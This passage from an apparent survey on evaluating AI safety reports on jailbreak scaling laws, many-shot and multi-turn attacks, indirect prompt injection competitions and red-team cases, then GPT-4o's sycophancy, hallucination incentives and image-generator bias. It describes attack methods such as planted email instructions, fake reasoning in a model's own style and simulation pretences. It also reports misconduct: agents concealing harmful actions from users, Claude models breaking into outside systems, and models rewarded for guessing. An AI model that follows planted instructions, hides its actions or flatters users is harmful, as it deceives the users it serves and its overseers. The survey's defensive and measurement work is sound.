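where ASR is the share of requests broken within *N* attempts, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted for each model. This is a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes use logarithmic scales. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 100 and 10,000 attempts correspond to a *b* of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves −log(ASR). Extending the line would put success at about 88% after 100,000 attempts. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, the researchers predicted success on text requests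 at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. They consistently underestimated the rates for the models that proved weakest.

The formula implies that every request eventually succeeds if it is attempted enough times, which no finite experiment can establish. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also disputes the fit, reporting that success does not follow a clean power law. The curve is a reasonable guide to what ten times as many attempts would achieve, but weak evidence about whether requests that have never succeeded eventually would.

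Evaluators' mistakes accumulate too. If an evaluator wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks, 100 harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment that repeated unchanged requests. The apparent success rate was 100% when the evaluator looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model judged the answers, and about 42% in an informal check by hand. Repetition did get past the safeguards for many requests, but at least half of the successes counted by looking for refusal phrases were evaluator errors.

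### How long inputs change behaviour

A long input can make a model more likely to fail on a single attempt, because the model adapts to the text it has already received. This adaptation, called in-context learning, requires no retraining. For instance, a user who includes several worked examples of a task often gets a better answer.

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) showed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt can undo its safety training. They placed a long series of invented exchanges before a harmful question. In each one, an assistant complied with a request it should have refused. The attack didn't work at all on Claude 2.0 with five examples, but it worked consistently with 256. The examples didn't need to be on the same topic as the final question, as long as they were varied enough.

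The researchers measured the probability that a model gave to particular harmful replies, which let them detect changes too small to show up in its actual answers. The average followed another power law:

average of −log(probability of the harmful reply) = *C* × *n*^(−α) + *K*,

where *n* is the number of examples. *C* reflects how unlikely the reply is to begin with, α how quickly further examples make it likelier, and *K* the level at which they stop helping.

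Safety training raised *C* but did not reduce α, even when it included examples of this attack, so such training postpones the failure. If *K* is zero and α is 0.5, the attacker needs four times as many examples when *C* doubles. Larger models tended to learn faster from the examples, so the attacker needed fewer.

Results on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, followed the same kind of curve. The attack therefore probably relies on ordinary in-context learning, which developers want to keep. Adding warnings before and after the prompt was a simpler safeguard and did better, reducing the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test with 205 examples. Anil and colleagues did not measure how the warnings affected ordinary use. Developers have since replaced all the models in the study, so its fitted values are weak evidence about current ones.

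### Persistence over several turns

Each turn of a conversation gives an attacker another attempt and adds to the text the model responds to. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced red-teamers to break four defences built on Meta's Llama 3. The test covered 240 harmful requests, and each tester had a chat window and up to 30 minutes per request. Against three of the defences, the testers' success rate was between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated single-turn attacks combined. Against the fourth, a closed system called Cygnet, they succeeded on 70.4% of requests, whereas its developers had reported no successes for automated attacks. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn.

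These defences were clearly weaker than single-turn tests had suggested, but the extra turns may not have been the main reason. Up to three people could try each request, sending as many messages as time allowed. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that a higher success rate in multi-turn attacks may simply reflect a larger search budget. *One-Shot is Enough* (2025) reports that when Li and colleagues' successful conversations were condensed into single prompts, they still worked 70.6% to 95.9% of the time, depending on the model and method, and sometimes did better than the original conversations.

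There is also evidence that using several turns has an effect separate from the number of attempts. *MultiBreak* (2026) found more failures in multi-turn conversations than in single prompts when each had only one attempt. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that the same content could produce different outcomes in one turn than in several, and that models that resisted one format did not necessarily resist the other. Some attacks need several turns because they split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless.

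More recent studies have followed conversations for longer. Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, citing cases in which distressed users came to harm after weeks of chatting. A second copy of each model played a persistent user who pursued one of two harmful goals, and a classifier judged every reply. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, depending on the model and the goal. The range fell to 38–61% by the sixth reply and 15–44% by the fifty-first.

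The simulated user's messages generally became safer, according to the same classifier, while the model's replies continued to get worse. This suggests the earlier conversation was still influencing the model, perhaps because it contained concessions. However, the classifier may have missed harmful intent in innocent-looking messages. The study also covered only two harmful goals, which is too few to show how common such declines are.

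The risk of an unsafe reply depends on what the user says next as well as on how long the conversation has lasted. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. Unsafe medical guidance appeared in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. In conversations that started safely, follow-ups that compared the user with other people drew unsafe guidance 79.9% of the time, while questions about pharmacies or obtaining drugs did so 21.5% of the time.

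The simple formula overestimates the failure rate in those results. If the three replies had failed independently, about 87% of conversations would have contained at least one unsafe reply. The actual figure was 71.6%, because failures tended to occur in the same conversations.

Leading commercial models also have this weakness, though to very different degrees. The technology company Cisco found that every leading model it tested failed against some multi-turn attacks, and the lowest attack success rate for any model was 7.89%.

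### A theoretical limit on safety training

A stronger claim is that safety training can never fully solve the problem, because some long enough prompt can produce any output that has a non-zero probability. The claim goes back to *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), who proved something narrower. They treated a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

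*P* = *w* × *P*(bad) + (1 − *w*) × *P*(good).

Here *w* is the weight of the badly behaved source before the model receives a prompt. Safety training makes *w* very small, but a prompt shifts the weights. The more the prompt resembles what the bad source would write, the more the model continues as that source would. If each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the bad source by *e*^β, the two sources reach equal weight after about log(1/*w*)/β sentences.

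That number can be small. Wolf and colleagues estimated from experiments with Llama models that log(1/*w*) was between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. If *w* is two in a billion, log(1/*w*) is about 20, so with β at 5 the prompt needs only four sentences. Making the bad source a thousand times rarer would add fewer than two sentences.

The proof requires *w* to be above zero, which is easy to satisfy because a language model normally gives every possible token at least a tiny probability. Two other assumptions are more questionable. The sources must stay distinguishable however long the prompt becomes, and the bad source must keep behaving badly whatever the prompt contains. Wolf and colleagues could not extract such sources from a real model, so their experiments used models trained to behave badly as stand-ins.

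The theorem also concerns the average behaviour of the model's next sentence, so it doesn't guarantee that an attacker can obtain a particular output, such as a long and accurate set of instructions. A conversation makes the attacker's task harder at first, because the model's refusals add weight to the good source. If the model starts to comply, its replies should have the opposite effect, which would fit the decline that Salmani and Lewis measured.

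The result applies to a model with fixed weights and no other protection. A separate filter could still block the harmful reply, and Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length could in theory act as a safeguard. Their work is a good reason to doubt that training alone will make a model unbreakable, but it doesn't show how hard a particular model is to break.

### What a clean test result shows

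Suppose that testers send a model *n* representative requests and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a product that handled a million similar requests a day would fail 10,000 times a day. Testers would need about three million clean trials to rule out a rate above one in a million.

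The bound is too low if the evaluator misses failures. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Repeating the same few requests also gives less information than running the same number of trials on different requests. Testers who get ten clean replies to each of 30 requests have run 300 trials but tested only 30 requests, so the model could still fail on nearly 10% of all requests.

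Red-team prompts are rarely a representative sample, because testers aim for the most serious harms and pursue whatever seems promising. Their success rate usually overstates how often ordinary users meet a failure, and it may understate what an attacker with more time could achieve. If testers find no failures, the 3/*n* bound doesn't apply, because 300 variations on one idea are not 300 random draws from what people will ask. To use the bound, a developer needs a random sample of real requests, which will contain few determined attacks.

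### Forecasting rare failures

The 3/*n* bound takes account only of whether each trial failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also measured how close each query came to failing. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. If a model answers *n* queries once each, the chance of at least one failure is

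1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ),

where each query has its own probability. This total can be high even if no single query is likely to fail.

Much of the risk comes from a few unusually effective queries, which a small test will probably miss. Jones and colleagues therefore estimated the elicitation probability, *p*, of every query in a small test and used the ten highest values to extrapolate to larger numbers of queries. They found that −log(*p*) for the worst query tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

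For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. A tester who sampled one reply to each query would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But if *p* is the worst query's chance of producing a harmful answer, −log(*p*) has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a 0.2% chance and the worst of 100,000 a 1.7% chance.

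The researchers tested the method on Claude models, with machine-written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings for predicting the worst query, 72% of forecasts were that accurate. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

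A forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten is still useful when an evaluation that found no failures would otherwise suggest no risk. However, most of these tests calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less computation to measure than the chance of any useful answer. A smaller experiment with full replies also gave accurate forecasts.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Attackers who study the model and adapt would break that assumption, as would users who find new uses for a product. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts after release, when developers can measure the queries people send.

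## Planted instructions and software flaws in AI products

Indirect prompt injection, which NIST also calls agent hijacking, can turn a request as ordinary as summarizing the morning's emails into an action the user never wanted.

### One stream of text

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens. The sequence includes the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the conversation so far and anything the model's tools return, such as the text of a web page. The software around the model tags each part with its source. Developers train the model to follow text tagged as the user's and to treat text tagged as a tool's as information.

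The tags are tokens too, however, and the model has to learn from examples how much weight to give them. It can't ignore the text inside the tool tags, because it needs that text for the task. A programmer can protect a database from SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. This defense isn't available for current language models, because they have no separate channel for instructions.

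A test case from Dziemian and colleagues shows how planted text turns into an action. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The assistant writes a tool call, a piece of structured text naming a function to run, and the surrounding software runs the function and returns the emails. One looks like marketing but contains an instruction to mark a different email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary.

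The model now continues a sequence that contains both the user's instruction and the attacker's. If it follows the attacker's, it writes a second tool call, which marks the deadline email as read. The software runs this call too, because it can't trace the call to the sentence that prompted it. The user gets a summary that omits the deadline.

### How models infer who is speaking

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how much models rely on the tags. They put the same passages of web text inside five kinds of tag and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from a model's activations. Because the words didn't change, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.

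They then applied the classifier to real users' messages inside tool tags, roughly the form a planted instruction takes. In four open models, it still gave these messages an average probability of 76–88% of being user text, and at most 20% of being tool output. Inside these models, text that sounds like a user therefore looks much like text with the user's tag, and the wording counts for more than the tag when the two conflict.

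This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. The researchers hid the same command, to send a private file to an outsider, in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They varied only the text around the command, which sometimes stated that the command came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the model registered the command least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it did so most strongly. This doesn't prove that the confusion caused the failures, because the surrounding text may have influenced the model in other ways.

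A second experiment gives better evidence of a cause. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the researchers added fake reasoning, in the target model's own style, to harmful requests. About 60% of these attacks succeeded on models that had resisted nearly all standard jailbreaks. When another model reworded the fake reasoning to remove the style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the models were not assessing the argument at all. The measurements of activations cover only open models with roughly 20 billion to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may make better use of the tags.

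### Training models to rank their sources

One remedy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, is to train a model on an explicit "instruction hierarchy" in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks tool output. However, Ye and colleagues describe later studies in which moving an instruction from one kind of tag to another often made no difference to a model's output, and models trained to separate their sources sometimes learned a shortcut, such as relying on the position of the text.

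A model may resist a planted instruction because it identifies the text as coming from an outside source, or because the text resembles attacks from its training. Ordinary benchmarks can't distinguish between these two reasons. Ye and colleagues argue that current models mostly rely on resemblance, which would explain why people who adapt their attacks still get past models with near-perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, training against more attacks, as OpenAI does with its automated attacker GPT-Red, will help most with attacks similar to those already tried. Relying on resemblance may also lead a model to refuse legitimate requests. For example, a model that has learned to treat every request to upload a file as an attack may refuse when the user asks for an upload.

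Developers can also state the ranking in their instructions to the model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a short policy of this kind, which tells an agent to treat tool output as data and ignore any instructions in it. Reflection, an AI company, tested the policy on its own model, Beam, and ten other open models, using two sets of everyday agent tasks. The attack was a planted message made to look as if it came from the user, and it succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's goal. The table gives the attack's success rates for five of the models.

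| Model | First set, no policy | First set, with policy | Second set, no policy | Second set, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The policy helped the weakest models most, and it changed scores on ordinary tasks by only a few percentage points in either direction. But that test used the same attack every time. In a separate test, Gray Swan used an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario and revise its approach. Single attempts to plant instructions rarely worked on Beam, but the attacker eventually succeeded in most scenarios. A model can therefore do very well against one fixed attack and still be vulnerable to a persistent attacker. Gray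 Swan used different agent software, so its test doesn't show how well Reflection's policy would have held up.

### A public competition with concealed attacks

In late 2025 Gray Swan invited the public to attack 13 leading models with planted instructions. According to Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people competing for a $40,000 prize fund made about 272,000 attempts over three weeks, and 8,648 succeeded. In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools for jobs such as shopping, banking or controlling a home. In another 15 it worked on computer code, and in the other eight it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. The published success rates exclude four scenarios from an opening round.

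An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply showed no sign of it. Most users read only that reply. A log of the agent's actions is often available but usually too long and complicated to check. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the reply for concealment and sometimes for other criteria, such as whether it misled the user.

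Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are lower than the rates of harmful action because an attack counted as a success only if the model's reply also concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply concealed the action in about 53% of those. For Claude Opus 4.5, the concealed share was about 24%. An attack that isn't concealed can still do damage, but the user has a chance to notice and undo it.

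Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scored scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Attacks succeeded most often against agents using tools (4.82% of attempts), followed by agents operating a screen (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). The coding scenarios drew on real transcripts, so they may have been closer to the models' safety training. Models' scores on a hard science test, used to measure general ability, were only weakly related to their resistance to attack, and with 13 models the relationship could easily be chance.

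Successes grew almost in proportion to attempts for every model, which shows that attackers could keep succeeding. It doesn't show that they kept finding new weaknesses, because the researchers removed only exact duplicates and counted slightly altered copies of one attack as separate successes. For some models, successes also sped up for a while, possibly when participants found an effective strategy and reused it.

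Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model, succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. A company that tests its defences with attacks found on a weak model may therefore overestimate how strong those defences are.

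Attacks also transferred between tasks. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks, all based on the pretence that the agent was in a simulation. Together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Because these weaknesses are so widely shared, one attack could affect many companies' products at once. However, participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may explain some of the transfer.

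The threat model favoured attackers in some respects. They saw the whole conversation before planting their text and knew which action the agent had to take, whereas a real scammer would usually have to guess. The organisers also asked companies to turn off the filters that normally protect their models, and most models ran without extended reasoning, which improved resistance in the one model tested with and without it.

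The threat model was otherwise strict, since attackers controlled only one piece of outside text and couldn't continue the attack over several turns. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn. That is reasonable given how much the attackers knew, but the rates are averages over people of very different skill and include every failed experiment on the way to a working attack. An expert who already has a strong attack could succeed much more often than 0.5% of the time.

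### Earlier and later rounds

Gray Swan had run a larger competition in March and April 2025. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, with more than 60,000 successes. Participants could attack an agent directly in the chat or plant instructions in outside material. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and planted ones in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, where the difference was greatest, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. These results fit the idea that models have particular trouble with instructions in the material they read.

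The fall from 27.1% to a range of 0.5–8.5% doesn't measure progress between the two competitions, because the earlier one did not require concealment and counted successes per session, which could include several attempts.

Gray Swan repeated the competition on planted instructions several times in 2026, and results are now available for newer models. Anthropic uses a benchmark developed with Gray Swan and the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes. TechFeed, a technology news site, reported in August that the benchmark contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. It replaced one from the 2025 competition, whose attacks hardly worked on Claude models any more. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduced the July results, which give the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

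| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every scenario had been equally easy to break, at least one of 15 independent attempts would have succeeded about 38% of the time. The actual figure was 20%, which suggests that Sol is more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others.

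OpenAI's own tests ranked its three GPT-5.6 models in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that planted instructions succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The two companies used different attacks, and the ranking evidently depends on which attacks are used. The rate can vary widely even for a single model. In the public competition, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. For an earlier Gray Swan benchmark that used strong attacks, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate of 4.7% for one try and 63% within 100 tries.

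The best models have continued to improve. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the planted-instruction benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published the same month, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it covers.

Gray Swan's latest round, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, began in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios every week. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that participants now attack models with safeguards on, which removes one of the main limits of the 2025 competition. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that testing agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, so fewer people are willing and able to do it.

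### Flaws outside the model

The same model can be safe in one product and vulnerable in another. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in two settings. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attacks succeeded. In a system where the model operated a screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 200 would succeed was 78.6%. Extra safeguards reduced that figure only to 57.1%.

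An informal public test of the same model was much more reassuring. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (2026), Irarrázaval describes inviting the public to email an assistant and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none of them got the secret. But the assistant was instructed not to reply, and after about 500 emails it wrote that it was probably in a security exercise. An assistant that answers its owner's mail every day would be easier to attack and might be less likely to treat an email as an attack. Willison (2026) thinks that training has made such attacks much harder, but still advises against systems in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

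Some attacks work without the model making any mistake. Microsoft's red team examined an AI product that processed videos and found that it used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that a specially made file could cause FFmpeg to send requests to addresses inside the system that outsiders could not reach, an attack called server-side request forgery. Safety training would not have prevented this, because the flaw was in the video software. Microsoft updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access, so that a future flaw in it would do less damage.

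Conventional software flaws can also expose what a model writes. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work by Weiss and colleagues, who reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. The encryption hid the words but not the length of each token, and Weiss and colleagues worked out much of the text from those lengths. Only a more secure way of sending the replies could fix this.

In another operation, Microsoft's team combined several weaknesses. The testers first used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover functions inside the application's code. They then planted instructions that led the model to write a script using those functions. When they ran the script, it extracted users' private data. The testers wrote all the injections by hand.

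Each step might look minor in isolation, because a list of function names is harmless by itself and a script does nothing until something runs it. Someone testing only the model would have no internal functions to discover, no private data to steal and no way to run the script. They might record that the model had written odd code and give the finding a low priority.

Testing a model alone can also exaggerate a danger, because a good input filter in the product may block a prompt that would get a harmful answer from the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore recommend attacking the complete system, including its filters, databases and other software.

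### What limiting an agent's permissions can do

Schneier writes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case. That may be too strong, because a future model could be designed to keep instructions and data apart, as a reader pointed out in reply. For present models, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model that reads untrusted text could produce any output and reveal any private information it has been given.

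On that assumption, the most dependable limits are those that other software enforces. An assistant without permission to send email can't forward a user's messages to a scammer, even if a planted instruction tells it to. Reflection applies this principle in a trial where Beam runs a vending business in the company's New York office. Andon Labs, its partner in the trial, enforces spending caps and requires a person to approve bank transfers. A persuasive message might convince Beam to try to overspend, but it can't raise the cap. Reflection also records what Beam tries to do, since even a blocked action may reveal a problem.

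Telling a model about a limit does not enforce it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models were told they had no internet access. A configuration error had given them access, and they broke into other organisations' systems.

Dziemian and colleagues also recommend designs that keep untrusted text from controlling what an agent does. For example, a system could plan its steps from the user's request before it opens any emails. An email could then supply a date or an address but could not add a step. The user in the earlier example asked only for a check of urgent messages, so this system would not mark the deadline email as read. The planted text could still distort the summary, because the model has to read an email to summarise it. Such a system would also struggle with a request like "do whatever my accountant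 asks in her last message", because the right steps depend on the email's contents.

Restricting permissions is least useful when the harmful action is one that the agent needs for its normal work. The competition's organisers deliberately chose such actions. An assistant that sorts email needs to mark messages as read, and a coding agent needs to change code. Taking away these permissions would prevent the attacks but make the agents much less useful.

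Asking a person to approve each action has a similar drawback. It is practical for an occasional bank transfer, but an agent may take dozens of small actions per task, and few users would check them all carefully. The approval request also has to show the action itself, because a planted instruction can distort the model's own description of it, as happened with the final replies in the competition.

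Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injection to be largely contained but not eliminated, as the buffer overflow has been. Buffer overflows are memory errors that were a major security problem in the early 2000s, before several layers of protection limited them. The comparison may be too optimistic. A program never needs to write beyond its allotted memory, so other software can block any attempt to do so, whereas an agent often has to act on what it reads.

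## Failures that need no attacker

An email assistant can mislead its user even if every message in the inbox is genuine. Developers train models by rewarding some replies over others, but the reward only roughly measures what they want. Models also learn from text and pictures that reflect people's biases. Both problems cause failures in ordinary use.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model much more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions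 that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

OpenAI traces the fault to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes replies, several reward signals rate them, and highly rated replies become more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

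For example, suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to favour flattery even though neither signal has changed.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test to measure how a small number of users reacted to the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and released the model because users had responded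 well, which it later described as the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause the fault. A thumbs-up records how a user feels about a reply at the time, and users may enjoy praise for a bad plan. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributes the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback.

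The expert testers noticed something that didn't show up in the figures, which is evidence for letting people talk to a model before its release. But their warning was vague, and one case isn't enough to tell how often such unease is justified. A company that blocked every update that felt slightly off might block many good ones.

A fixed test could probably have caught the problem. It might present false beliefs and reckless plans to the old and new versions and count how often each one agrees. OpenAI had already discouraged sycophancy in its published principles, and its staff had discussed the risk, but the release process had no test for it. In April 2025, no one had yet decided that flattery was serious enough to measure and to hold up a release. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process, and Gray Swan includes a sycophancy benchmark in its public tracker.

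### Why models make things up

A model rewarded for correct answers can also learn to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

The explanation starts with pre-training. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays do not, so a model that has never read a person's birthday has no way to work it out. Kalai and colleagues connect the task of writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. They imagine a set of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort them using the model's own probabilities. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They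 then prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are false. |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and pre-training tends to keep δ small. A model that misclassifies 10% of birthday statements will therefore get at least about 20% wrong when it writes its own.

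Kalai and colleagues also derive a minimum error rate from how often facts appear in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training. Their reasoning is that if many facts appear only once, many others don't appear at all.

These results don't make fabrication inevitable. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never fabricate anything, though it would be useless. Later training could teach a model to say this only when it should, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages it.

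Two models take a hypothetical test of 100 questions. Both answer the same 70 correctly, and on each of the other 30 their best guess has a 20% chance of being right. One model answers "I don't know" to those 30, and the other guesses, getting six right and 24 wrong on average. The table gives their expected scores when a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that admits ignorance | Model that guesses |
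|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 76 |
| 1 point | 70 | 52 |
| 9 points | 70 | −140 |

Without a penalty for falsehoods, the model that produced 24 of them scores higher, so a developer choosing between the two on this score would pick it.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, as part of each question, to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*. A wrong answer then costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, the expected score for answering is

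*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of one point, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of nine.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, a language model scores each reply on a scale, and an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a reasonable reply that contains fabrications. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument about right-or-wrong grading. It adds that a reward model (a program that scores replies during training) can encourage detailed fabrications if it favours long, confident answers.

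The argument proves what such grading rewards, but not how much fabrication would fall if the grading changed. Some errors come from a lack of skill instead. The model that got Kalai's birthday wrong also couldn't reliably count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while a related model that reasons step by step could. A penalty for guessing would at best have made the first model decline to answer.

Fixed tests catch fabrication well when the right answers are known and the scoring separates wrong answers from missing ones. Such tests already exist, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more will help while the best-known benchmarks still reward guessing. Fixed tests work less well for open-ended replies, such as a biography of an obscure person, because someone has to check every claim.

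### Bias in an image generator

If a user asks for a picture of a boss without mentioning gender, an image generator fills in the missing detail from patterns in its training images. If most of the bosses in those images are men, it will tend to draw a man. It can also exaggerate the pattern. For example, a generator that favours the most typical image might draw men 95% of the time when men made up 70% of the bosses in its training data.

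Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's red team tested an image generator for gender bias. They wrote prompts that described people in everyday situations without specifying their gender, such as a secretary standing and talking to a seated boss in a conference room. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the images by hand. They published four representative images but no counts, so their account is more useful as a method than as evidence of how biased the generator was.

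The repetition is essential because one picture of a male boss is unobjectionable. The failure is a pattern across many pictures, which even a careful tester could miss by looking at each image only once. Fifty images are enough to reveal a large imbalance. If all 50 bosses were men, the generator's true share of women would be no more than about 6% by the 3/*n* rule. If 35 were men, the true share of men could be anywhere from about 57% to 83%, too wide a range to show whether a small change to the model had helped.

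This procedure is already close to a fixed test. Once a team has chosen the prompts, anyone can send them to the next version of the generator and compare the results, and a program could do much of the labelling. People still have to decide which stereotypes to look for, because prompts about bosses and secretaries would not show how the generator depicts criminals or people from a particular country. They also have to decide what result to aim for, since an equal split and the actual proportions in the workforce are both defensible.

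### Users in distress

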